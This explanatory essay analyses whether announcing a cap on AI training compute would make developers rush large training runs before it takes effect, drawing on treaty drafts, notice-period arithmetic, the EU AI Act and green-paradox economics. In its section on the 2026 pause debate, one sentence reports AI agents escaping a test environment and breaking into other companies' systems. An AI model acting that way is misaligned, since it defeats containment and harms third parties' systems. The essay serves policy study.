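# Racing to train before an announced AI compute cap takes effect

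## What a cap on training compute is, and what its start date decides

A cap on training compute, or compute cap, is a rule that forbids training an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation. Researchers and campaigners have proposed such caps as a way to slow or halt the development of AI systems that might escape human control. No government had adopted one by December 2026. Laws and treaties take months or years to make, largely in public, so developers would know about a cap well before it took effect. If they could keep any models they finished before then, they would have a reason to hurry. How much they could gain by hurrying depends on how high the cap is and on a few dates in its text.

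### Training runs and how to measure them

A modern AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights, which a program uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights start out random. During a training run, the computer has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over trillions of words. The developer occasionally saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that point in the run. The first and usually largest stage of training is pre-training. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

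A trained model is a file that its holder can copy and run on far less hardware than training required. A ban on training therefore leaves every existing model usable unless the rule covers them separately.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into all this training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (FLOP is an amount, like kilometres driven. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, is a speed.) For a language model there is a handy approximation:

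C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or part of one), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The six is the sum of two operations to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, uses 37 billion weights per token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

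The other way to get the figure is to multiply the number of chips by their working speed and by the time they run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) did this for sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The sixteen chips cost around $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same pace per chip, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months.

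### Why regulators would count operations

People who propose caps worry about what a model can do, and Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit capability directly. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it exists, and a ban on training needs a test that works before the run starts. Compute can provide that test because developers have to plan it in advance, and it requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors can look for. Larger runs have also generally produced more capable models.

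But the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, because researchers find better algorithms and better data. The MIRI draft relies on an estimate that it has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes C₀ FLOP today would take C₀ / 3ᵗ after t years, so something that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would take 10²⁵ in about two years and 10²⁴ in a little over four. This rate is an average, and some single advances have brought much larger gains. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 by itself.

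Better data may improve training efficiency more than better methods do. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public methods and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better methods 3.7-fold. But their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the lowest cap anyone has proposed, and the relative gains could be different at the frontier.

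The strongest recent evidence that training compute is becoming a less reliable measure of capability comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan credited fast algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and considers training compute an insufficient guide to capability. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone can miss capable models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June.

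In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) pointed out that Kaplan's figure includes post-training and called the news really bad for agreements that depend on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that how bad it is depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Kaplan's figure applies only to "most" models, and Nesov guesses that the largest Claude models did exceed 10²⁶.

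### Proposals from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware by international agreement. Four of them, all from 2025, set a level of training compute above which runs would be illegal: the MIRI draft, *Building the Pause Button* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues (including Koopmanschap), *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

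| Proposal | Runs banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Existing models over the ban line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B and dozens more |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | Llama 3.1 405B, among others |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | unclear; developers rarely publish figures this high |
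| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | unclear, for the same reason |

The lowest and highest caps differ by a factor of a thousand. Many models would already have exceeded a cap of 10²⁴ before it was proposed. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above that level in mid-2025. They put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Meta reports that Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is above the second cap and far below the third. A cap of 10²⁷ would affect few existing models, perhaps none, and its notice period would matter mainly for models not yet trained.

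Miotti and colleagues would also limit the speed of a computing cluster to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and Aguirre would limit it to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes just under four months at the higher limit and more than three years at the lower one. If the lower limit applied from the day of the announcement, a developer could not finish such a run within any ordinary notice period.

The MIRI draft is the most useful of the four for questions of timing because it is written as treaty text, with definitions and deadlines. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each would hold a veto over the technical body that runs the scheme. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.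 Any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be housed in a declared facility, and the coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which would otherwise triple the effective compute available under a fixed cap each year. Enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate from there. Scher and colleagues imagine the halt lasting decades if necessary, and concede that the political will for it does not exist.

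### The timeline of a cap

Suppose, as an invented example, that two governments negotiate a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2028 | Diplomats begin talks in private |
| 1 June 2028 | A joint statement announces the cap |
| 1 December 2028 | The two governments sign the treaty |
| 1 June 2029 | The treaty enters into force |
| 1 March 2030 | Inspectors finish registering and checking all large clusters |

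The announcement date is the first day on which a public statement or text gives developers reason to expect a cap. Here it is 1 June 2028. Signature six months later makes the cap more likely but does not yet ban anything. The cap enters into force, meaning it becomes legally binding, on 1 June 2029. The time between announcement and entry into force is the notice period. Here it is twelve months, roughly three times as long as 100,000 H100s would need for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

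For the next nine months, the ban is law but inspectors cannot yet be sure that everyone is obeying it. Some gap of this kind is hard to avoid. The MIRI draft gives states 120 days from entry into force to find their chip clusters, move them into declared facilities and hand over a register. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably spot a facility with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment, but that detection gets much harder below that size. They also warn that an owner who tries to hide a facility might conceal even a larger one. Under a low cap, inspectors have to find much smaller sites, because 1,000 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under two weeks, while 10,000 need about four months to reach 10²⁶.

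The example also includes three models, all above 10²⁶ FLOP. A company finished training Alder in 2027. It began Birch in August 2028, after the announcement, and finished it in February 2029. It began Cedar in April 2029, and the run was half done on 1 June.

What happens to Alder, Birch and Cedar depends first on the cutoff date, which determines which models count as trained before the cap. This date can differ from the day the treaty enters into force. If the treaty sets the cutoff at 1 June 2029 and lets the company keep and use models trained before then (known as grandfathering), Alder and Birch become exempted models. If the cutoff were a year earlier, on the announcement date, only Alder would qualify, and the company would have gained nothing by training Birch. Cedar exists only as a checkpoint on 1 June 2029, so the treaty would need a separate provision to settle whether an unfinished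 run counts.

The alternative to grandfathering is rollback, in which the treaty would require the company to withdraw, lock away or delete models above the cap even though it trained them before the cutoff. Arms control has precedents for this, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships that were legal when they built them. But a file that thousands of people have downloaded is harder to get rid of than a warship, and Scher and colleagues give that as their reason for leaving older models in use. Their draft grandfathers models trained before the treaty enters into force but limits further training, so the company would keep Birch.

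### Where things stood in December 2026

No cap on training compute has become law. Several bills to regulate frontier AI are before the US Congress, and researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties that no government backs. Compute thresholds in legislation trigger duties but don't stop anyone from training. California's SB 53, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to determine which developers must publish safety information.

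The companies have begun to discuss limits of their own, though not necessarily on compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a November proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers compare models by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any post-training. Each company could then promise not to pass a given level until it can monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. Three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A limit on loss alone could therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, as could a compute cap that counted only pretraining. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting every kind of training.

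In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest restricting the total compute a company spends on making its models more capable, either by law or by voluntary commitment. Because the limit would apply to the company's total and not to any single training run, a company could still train a very large model by cutting back its other research.

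Some companies have also paused briefly and voluntarily. Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next large model until January 2027. In the exchange with backslashN, Nesov guesses that this run will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would exceed every cap in the table of proposals.

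## The argument that announcing a cap speeds up training

Anthropic can put off its next large run until January 2027 and lose only some weeks, because the run will still be legal then. If governments had announced a cap starting on 1 January, the same delay would mean the company couldn't do the run at all. Announcing a cap could therefore lead to more large training runs in the months before it takes effect. Economists call a similar argument about fossil fuels the green paradox.

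Such a rush could defeat the purpose of the cap. Scher and colleagues write that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, but the MIRI draft mostly controls training. The draft also assumes that AI companies will know about the agreement before it takes effect, and suggests that they use the time to install security equipment for the inspectors, but they could also use it to train models.

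### Five premises

The argument depends on five claims:

1. Developers believe that a cap is coming.
2. They expect to keep the models they finish before the cutoff date.
3. An exempted model gains value under the cap, because rivals can no longer train its equal.
4. Developers can do more large-scale training during the notice period than they would have done without the announcement.
5. The expected gain exceeds the cost of hurrying.

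If any of these is false, the announcement should not cause a surge.

Developers have some reason to expect grandfathering, since the MIRI draft, the most detailed text available, allows it. The draft allows it because nobody can recall openly released weights. That reason doesn't apply to a model that a company keeps on its own servers, because a government could order the company to delete it. The most valuable models trained in a rush would probably be closed ones like this, so a developer that has read the draft closely should not count on the exemption.

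### When hurrying pays

A simple condition combines the remaining premises. A developer that expects a cap should rush if

V(1 − r) > C

V is how much better off the developer is under the cap with an exempted model than without one. For a company this is mostly profit, and for a state it could be military advantage. The developer's estimate of the chance of rollback is r. C is the cost of hurrying, such as lost customers, premium prices for chips, and mistakes in a run that began too early. It excludes what the developer would have spent on training anyway.

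The developer pays C whether or not the exemption survives, but gets V only if it does, which has probability 1 − r. Suppose V is $10 billion, C is $3 billion and the developer puts the chance of rollback, r, at 40%. The expected payoff is $6 billion, which is more than the cost, so the developer should rush. Rushing would stop being worthwhile only if r rose above 1 − C/V, or 70%. If V were $4 billion, that threshold would be 25%. A penalty on top of withdrawal would lower both thresholds.

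V also depends on what rivals do. Take two developers that would each earn $10 billion under the cap if neither hurried. If only one hurries, it earns $16 billion before paying the $3 billion cost, and the other earns $4 billion. If both hurry, neither gets ahead, and each earns $10 billion before the cost. Ignoring rollback, one developer's profits in billions of dollars would be:

| | Rival waits | Rival hurries |
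|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 10 | 4 |
| Developer hurries | 13 | 7 |

Hurrying leaves the developer $3 billion better off whatever its rival does, so both hurry, and each ends up with $7 billion when it could have had $10 billion. V is $6 billion in each column, but when the rival hurries, all of it comes from not falling behind.

In the summer of 2026, Axios described the AI companies' position in similar terms in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". A deadline would add to that pressure because labs that fell behind could not catch up later.

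### Why a stricter and longer cap raises the stakes

Under a cap, rivals can still catch up with an exempted model by getting more out of each operation. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, then a model trained with E FLOP stays ahead of new models trained at a cap of K FLOP for

t = log₃(E / K) years

For an exempted model of 10²⁷ FLOP, that gives:

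| Cap | Years until a legal model matches it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.1 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.2 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.3 |

Suppose the lead is worth $2 billion a year. Then V is about $4 billion under the highest of these caps and almost $13 billion under the lowest, if the cap lasts long enough. If governments lifted the cap after a year, V would be little more than $2 billion in all three cases, because rivals could start training large models again. If the treaty also held back research into better algorithms, as the MIRI draft would, the lead could last about as long as the cap. The caps that would slow AI most therefore also give developers the strongest reason to train before the caps take effect.

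Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported for NPR that critics think a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up. This is the third premise from the smaller firms' point of view.

Distillation and competition among exempted models both reduce V, though. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, partly because the American models they distill from would be less capable. By the same logic, an exempted model on public sale would help rivals improve their own models within the cap. Competition reduces V because 50 to 100 models were already above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, so a developer would gain little from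 one more model just above that level. It would want one much larger than anything its rivals have.

### How much training fits into a notice period

The MIRI draft's appendix works out how quickly clusters of different sizes could break its limits. A cluster with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 10,000 seconds, which is less than three hours. At the same speed per chip, larger runs would take:

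| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 days | 12 days |

With 100,000 chips and four months' notice, a developer could complete one run of 10²⁷ FLOP or ten consecutive runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. With a year's notice, it could complete three runs of 10²⁷ FLOP.

These times assume that the chips use a fast, low-precision number format and work at half their theoretical speed throughout, which Scher and colleagues call "realistic but optimistic". At a quarter of the theoretical speed, 117 days would become 234, and the developer would miss a four-month deadline. The times also exclude preparing data and testing the design. Four months would be enough for a 10²⁷ run on 100,000 chips only if the developer were almost ready to start when the cap was announced.

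Developers might have much more notice than the time between a cap's formal announcement and its entry into force. Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical route to their treaty in which the United States and China first issue a joint declaration, then exchange information, then negotiate the ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and finally put it into effect. Developers that followed the talks could anticipate the ban from an early stage.

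Developers could also add chips during a long notice period. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. If prices stayed constant, a company growing at Anthropic's pace would have four times as much computing power at the end of a year's notice as at the start.

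### Whether developers could go any faster

One objection is that the leading developers are already training as fast as they can. They are competing to build better models first, they buy as many chips as they can get, and a company that launches late loses customers even without a cap. If they can't go any faster, announcing a cap would give them another reason to hurry but would not speed up training.

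But AI companies use much of their computing power for other work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives illustrative figures for how an AI company might divide its compute. Research to make models more capable gets 64%, which includes experiments, generating data and the training runs themselves. Serving customers gets 19%, and 7% is idle. Most of the rest goes to other research and to monitoring for misuse.

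If that company moved every customer chip to capabilities research, the research share would rise from 64% to 83%, a factor of 1.3. If the training run sped up in proportion, it would take 90 days instead of 117. The company would give up a lot to save 27 days, since it would have no sales in the meantime and its customers would go to rivals. Moving half of the customer chips would raise the research share by a factor of only 1.15.

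Anthropic's real figures look broadly similar. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. If research and development accounted for all the rest, giving it the customers' share too would increase its compute by a factor of less than 1.5.

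The company may gain more speed by moving chips within its research budget. Larsen and Dean's 64% covers many experiments as well as the large run that produces the next model. Suppose the run uses a quarter of that, or 16% of the company's chips. Suspending the experiments and giving their chips to the run would then quadruple its speed, cutting 117 days to 29, without taking any chips from customers. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a run needs chips with fast connections between them, and the developer needs some of the experiments to get the run right. But many experiments prepare for later, larger models that the cap would rule out, so the company would lose less by dropping those experiments.

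So even companies that use nearly all their chips could make a single training run considerably larger, though their total research could grow only modestly. Larsen and Dean want companies to move compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work instead. They estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. If a similar limit applied from the day governments announced a cap, a company could not take chips from its customers to rush training, and it would have to cut its research below the usual level.

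### If compute is not the bottleneck

A more awkward objection is that most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Kaplan. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could do that much training in twelve days, and by the autumn Anthropic was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year. It could presumably have trained many of those models with more compute, and chose not to. Perhaps it lacked good data, better methods or time for its researchers to work out what to try next. A deadline wouldn't supply any of these, so a developer that rushed might end up with a bigger model that was hardly any better.

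But Anthropic made those choices when it wasn't expecting a cap. When a developer can always train a larger model next year, it makes sense to keep runs small and wait for better methods. Once a cap is coming, the developer can still find better methods later but won't be able to train a larger model. A wasteful run of 10²⁷ FLOP may then be worth doing if the developer can improve the model afterwards. The MIRI draft would make that difficult, because it limits further training of an older model to 10²³ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of what the original run would use.

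Kaplan's figure may also leave out Anthropic's strongest models, which matter most here. In a comment on backslashN's post, Nesov guesses that the largest Claude models took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If that is right, Anthropic did want more compute for its strongest models.

The strength of the objection depends on how high the cap is. If developers can build the best models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a cap of 10²⁷ takes almost nothing from them, V is close to zero, and they have no reason to rush. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would put the successors of today's models out of reach, and developers might respond by finishing several models of ordinary size early, without needing a giant run.

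### Doubt that the cap will come

Governments often announce things that never happen. If q is the developer's estimate of the chance that the cap takes effect, the condition becomes

q × V(1 − r) > C

With the earlier figures (V of $10 billion, r of 40% and C of $3 billion), the developer should rush only if it thinks the cap is more likely than not. In December 2026, no developer has reason to put q close to that high.

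However, doubt would fade as a real cap made progress. In the invented timeline, the two governments sign the treaty halfway through the twelve-month notice period. Suppose the developer puts q at 30% after the announcement and 60% after the signature. The expected gain is then $1.8 billion after the announcement, too little to justify a run, and $3.6 billion after the signature, which is enough. The developer waits for the signature and then starts, with six months left for a run that takes four. Doubt delays the rush in this case, and would prevent it only if the cap seemed unlikely until too little time was left for a run.

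If the cap never arrived, a developer that had rushed would also lose less than it might seem, because it would still have a large new model to sell, and sooner than planned.

### The EU deadline of August 2025

The EU's AI Act gave developers extra time to comply if they released their models before a set date. Its duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began on 2 August 2025, but a developer that put a model on the EU market before then has until 2 August 2027 to comply for that model. Developers must document each model, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. They must also assess and reduce serious risks from the largest models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act entered into force in August 2024, so companies had at least a year's notice of the date.

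There was no obvious rush to beat it. Some of the best-known releases from the weeks around the deadline were:

| Date in 2025 | Release |
|---|---|
| 9 July | Grok 4 (xAI) |
| 11 July | Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) |
| 28 July | GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) |
| 1 August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) |
| 5 August | Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) and gpt-oss (OpenAI) |
| 7 August | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |

Google released Deep Think one day before the deadline, but it was a mode of Gemini 2.5, which had been available for months. Opus 4.1 was likewise an update to a model from May. GPT-5 is the most informative case, because OpenAI had presumably finished training it by the end of July and could have had two extra years to comply by launching it six days earlier.

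OpenAI may not have been ready, but the reward for launching early was also small. The Act did not stop a rival from releasing an equally good model on 3 August, so an early launch didn't make a model any scarcer. It only postponed some paperwork, and the Commission could not fine anyone over these duties until August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had also agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice, which includes many of the same duties. With V so low, the inequality predicts no rush, even though C was also low.

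The case is therefore evidence against the idea that every cutoff date will set off a rush, but it is weak evidence about a cap that would make large models permanently scarce. It also covers only a handful of releases, with no proper baseline. The EU's cutoff applied to the date of release, while a compute cap would apply to the date of training, which companies rarely publish.

### Training plans during the 2026 pause debate

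In the summer of 2026, limits on AI development began to look more plausible. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' petition. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

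Public signs from these months mostly suggest that companies slowed training, which is evidence against the claim that talk of limits is enough to cause a rush. Altman said OpenAI had paused training after its own agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, wrote in August that the frontier seemed "sort of paused", although there was no formal agreement. Anthropic later postponed its next large run. None of the companies has said it brought a run forward because it expected limits, though a company that had done so would have little reason to announce it.

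Anthropic's spending is the closest thing to a sign of acceleration. Downing's figure for the first half of 2026 averages about $4.5 billion a quarter, and You puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. Fourfold annual growth would have raised spending to only about $7.5 billion. But the Downing and You figures may not cover the same costs. The company's filing also lists about $800 billion in chip contracts, so much of its spending probably follows from decisions made well before the summer.

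The debate was also a poor test of the argument, because nobody had announced a date or promised to exempt existing models. A real surge should be much easier to see in how companies divide their compute than in their total spending. At Anthropic's rate of growth, total spending rises by a factor of 1.3 every ten weeks anyway. The company in Larsen and Dean's example could expand its research by the same factor if it cut off all its customers. Anthropic published a snapshot of its compute allocation in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and expects the numbers to shift if companies coordinate on slowing down.

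## The green paradox in climate policy

Governments have often announced limits on pollution years before enforcing them, and economists have studied what coal and oil markets did in the meantime. Much of this work responds to the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn, who warned that climate policy could speed up global warming, an effect he called the green paradox. If owners of oil and coal expect governments to restrict fossil fuels later, they may extract and sell more now.

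### Selling now or later

Sinn (2008), in *Public policies against global warming*, starts from the choice facing someone who owns oil in the ground. The owner can extract a barrel today, sell it and invest the money, or leave it and sell it next year. Suppose a barrel sells for $50 today, extraction costs nothing and money earns 10% a year. Selling now gives the owner $55 next year, so waiting pays only if next year's price will be higher than that. As owners sell more today, today's price falls and next year's rises, until both choices pay the same. The price then grows at the rate of interest, i:

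P₂ = (1 + i) × P₁

This is Hotelling's rule, which the economist Harold Hotelling published in 1931. If every barrel costs the same amount g to extract, the profit per barrel, rather than the price, has to grow at that rate: P₂ − g = (1 + i) × (P₁ − g).

Suppose owners have two years to sell 95 million barrels, after which any left are worthless. Buyers take 50 million barrels a year at $50 a barrel, and one million fewer for each extra dollar. The table shows what owners sell if they expect no policy, a tax of $21 a barrel in year 2, or a cap of 25 million barrels in year 2.

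| Policy in year 2 | Sales in year 1 | Price in year 1 | Sales in year 2 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 million | $50 | 45 million | $55 |
| Tax of $21 | 60 million | $40 | 35 million | $65 |
| Cap of 25 million | 70 million | $30 | 25 million | $75 |

With the tax, an owner who stuck to the original plan would keep $34 of the $55 price in year 2, but could sell the same barrel for $50 in year 1. Owners therefore move sales forward until $40 in year 1 is worth as much to them as the $44 they keep in year 2. The cap has a larger effect, because owners must sell 70 million barrels in year 1 or not at all. In all three cases, buyers burn the full 95 million barrels.

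The tax in the example brings sales forward because it is higher in the second year. If extraction is free, a tax that takes the same percentage of the price every year gives owners no reason to change their plans. If extraction has a cost, the tax rate can rise a little without speeding up sales. Sinn calculates that the rate can grow each year by a percentage equal to the owner's discount rate multiplied by extraction costs as a share of the oil price, which was about 15% in 2006. At a discount rate of 10%, a tax of 20% could rise to 20.3% the next year, and any faster increase would bring sales forward.

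### The weak and strong forms

Whether a rush raises the total also depends on extraction costs. Suppose each barrel in the example costs $42 to extract. Without any policy, owners sell 48 million barrels in year 1 and 47 million in year 2, at a profit of $10 and then $11 a barrel. If they expect the cap of 25 million in year 2, they sell more in year 1, but stop at 58 million barrels, when the price has dropped to $42. They sell another 25 million in year 2, and the remaining 12 million stay in the ground. The cap increases first-year emissions by about a fifth but cuts the two-year total from 95 million barrels to 83 million.

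Gerlagh (2009), in *Too Much Oil*, separates these two effects. In the weak form of the green paradox, as Ritter and Schopf summarise it, announcing a greener policy raises near-term emissions. In the strong form, the policy increases total climate damage. The example with extraction costs shows the weak form without the strong one. When extraction is free, the strong form is possible even though total emissions stay the same, because the carbon enters the air sooner and has longer to do harm. Gerlagh finds that rising extraction costs work against the strong form, and that both forms may disappear if other energy sources are imperfect substitutes for fossil fuels.

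### Coal before the Acid Rain Program

*Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) was the first empirical test of the paradox. It examined a law that President George H. W. Bush signed in November 1990, which capped sulphur dioxide emissions from American power plants. The cap applied to 263 of the older, dirtier generating units from January 1995, and to most of the rest from 2000. Mine owners had four years' notice that coal, especially high-sulphur coal, would become harder to sell. If Sinn's argument was right, coal should have become cheaper during those years, and the plants facing the 1995 deadline should have burned more of it and switched to coal with more sulphur.

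Di Maria and colleagues used monthly records of coal deliveries from 1986 to 1994. The spot price, which plants pay for coal bought outside long-term contracts, was 9% (14 cents per million British thermal units) lower in 1990–1992 than in the three years before. The discount for high-sulphur coal grew by about 40%. But the price comparison has no control group, and by the same estimates the price had risen by 17 cents between 1987 and 1988, before anyone proposed the cap. The growing sulphur discount is better evidence that the market was reacting to the law.

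The study found no general increase in coal use at plants facing the 1995 deadline, compared with other plants in the same states. The exception was plants that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market, which increased their use by 14% to 17% relative to the other plants facing the deadline. From 1991 onwards, plants facing the deadline bought cleaner coal on the spot market, not dirtier coal as predicted. It contained roughly 5% to 7% less sulphur than expected from the comparison. The shift was larger in states where regulators had to approve a plant's compliance plan in advance.

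Di Maria and colleagues suggest that cheaper coal didn't lead to more burning because most of the plants already ran near full capacity, contracts of about ten years fixed much of their supply, and expanding an ageing plant for a four-year opportunity made no sense. AI developers would be less constrained, because they can move chips from experiments to one large run even if long contracts fix their total supply. The result for compliance plans may apply better to AI developers. If they had to file their training plans with a regulator as soon as a cap was announced, they would find it harder to schedule a rush and might start adapting early, as the power plants did.

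### Market reactions to a US climate bill

In June 2009 the US House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped national greenhouse gas emissions. The Senate worked on a similar bill until spring 2010, when Senator Lindsey Graham abandoned it. *Green Expectations* (Lemoine 2013) used the Senate bill's collapse to test whether the prospect of a cap had been making coal cheaper. If it had, the price of coal should have risen afterward.

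Coal futures, which are contracts for later delivery, did rise, apparently because companies began storing more coal, which they had less reason to do while a cap seemed likely. The published version of *Green expectations* estimates that the legislative process may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by April 2010, only about 0.2% of annual US emissions. Lemoine also concludes that the bill would eventually have reduced cumulative emissions if it had passed, so the case fits the weak form of the paradox but not the strong one.

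Norman and Schlenker (2024) object in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which was unfolding the same week, could have moved energy prices by itself. It is also unclear when traders learned of Graham's decision. In a prediction market on the bill, the odds fell by five points on Saturday and five more on Sunday, then regained almost five on Monday, the day Lemoine studied, for a net fall of about five points over the three days.

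Norman and Schlenker's own test uses daily price changes instead of a single event. From May 2009 to December 2010, people could buy a contract that paid one dollar if the United States set up a cap-and-trade system by the end of 2010. The contract's price in cents gives the market's estimate of the probability, which never went above 57%. They compared daily changes in this price with daily changes in oil futures prices, controlling for stock market movements. They estimated that raising the probability from zero to 100% would have lowered oil futures prices by 3.44%. Using only the 26 days when the probability moved by at least five percentage points, they estimated a 7.08% drop. Copper and aluminium prices, which also depend on economic growth, didn't react, so fears about growth probably don't explain the fall in oil prices.

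The researchers conclude from the price effect that passing the bill would have raised world oil use by about 2%, in line with their model's assumption that people use 0.59% more oil for each 1% fall in price. They did not observe the extra consumption directly, but oil stocks fell along with prices, as expected if people were using more. The price evidence is fairly convincing, but the 2% figure is less certain because drivers and factories take time to change how much oil they use.

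Oil markets reacted to a bill that never passed, so a compute cap might also affect developers' behaviour well before governments adopted it. Developers' response would be more abrupt, however, because a developer has to commit to a whole training run, while an oil producer can sell slightly more when the odds of regulation rise slightly.

### Falling investment as an opposing force

Extracting and burning fuel also takes wells, mines and power plants, which investors expect to use for decades. Investors who expect strict climate policy may stop building them long before it starts. *Divestment prevails over the green paradox when anticipating strong future climate policies* (Bauer, McGlade and colleagues, 2018) compared this drop in investment with early extraction in computer simulations of energy markets. The simulations used carbon prices that reached between $25 and $300 a ton by 2050,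 with different delays before the price began. Seed Daily reported that lower investment outweighed early extraction in almost all cases, except when carbon pricing started very late. But IISD, a Canadian research institute, points out that the model assumes governments can commit to strong policies years ahead and that investors believe them.

*The End of Oil* (Kellogg 2024) examines the same question for a long decline in oil demand. In the main case, as Norman and Schlenker describe it, demand grows until 2030 and then shrinks to nothing over 75 years. Drilling new wells stops being profitable, and some oil stays in the ground. If 15% of demand remains at the end, producers extract almost all the oil. With the best-supported inputs, the paper finds that the effect of lower investment outweighs the green paradox. Anticipating the decline raises total extraction substantially only if investments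 pay off quickly and producers discount the future as little as buyers of US Treasury bills do.

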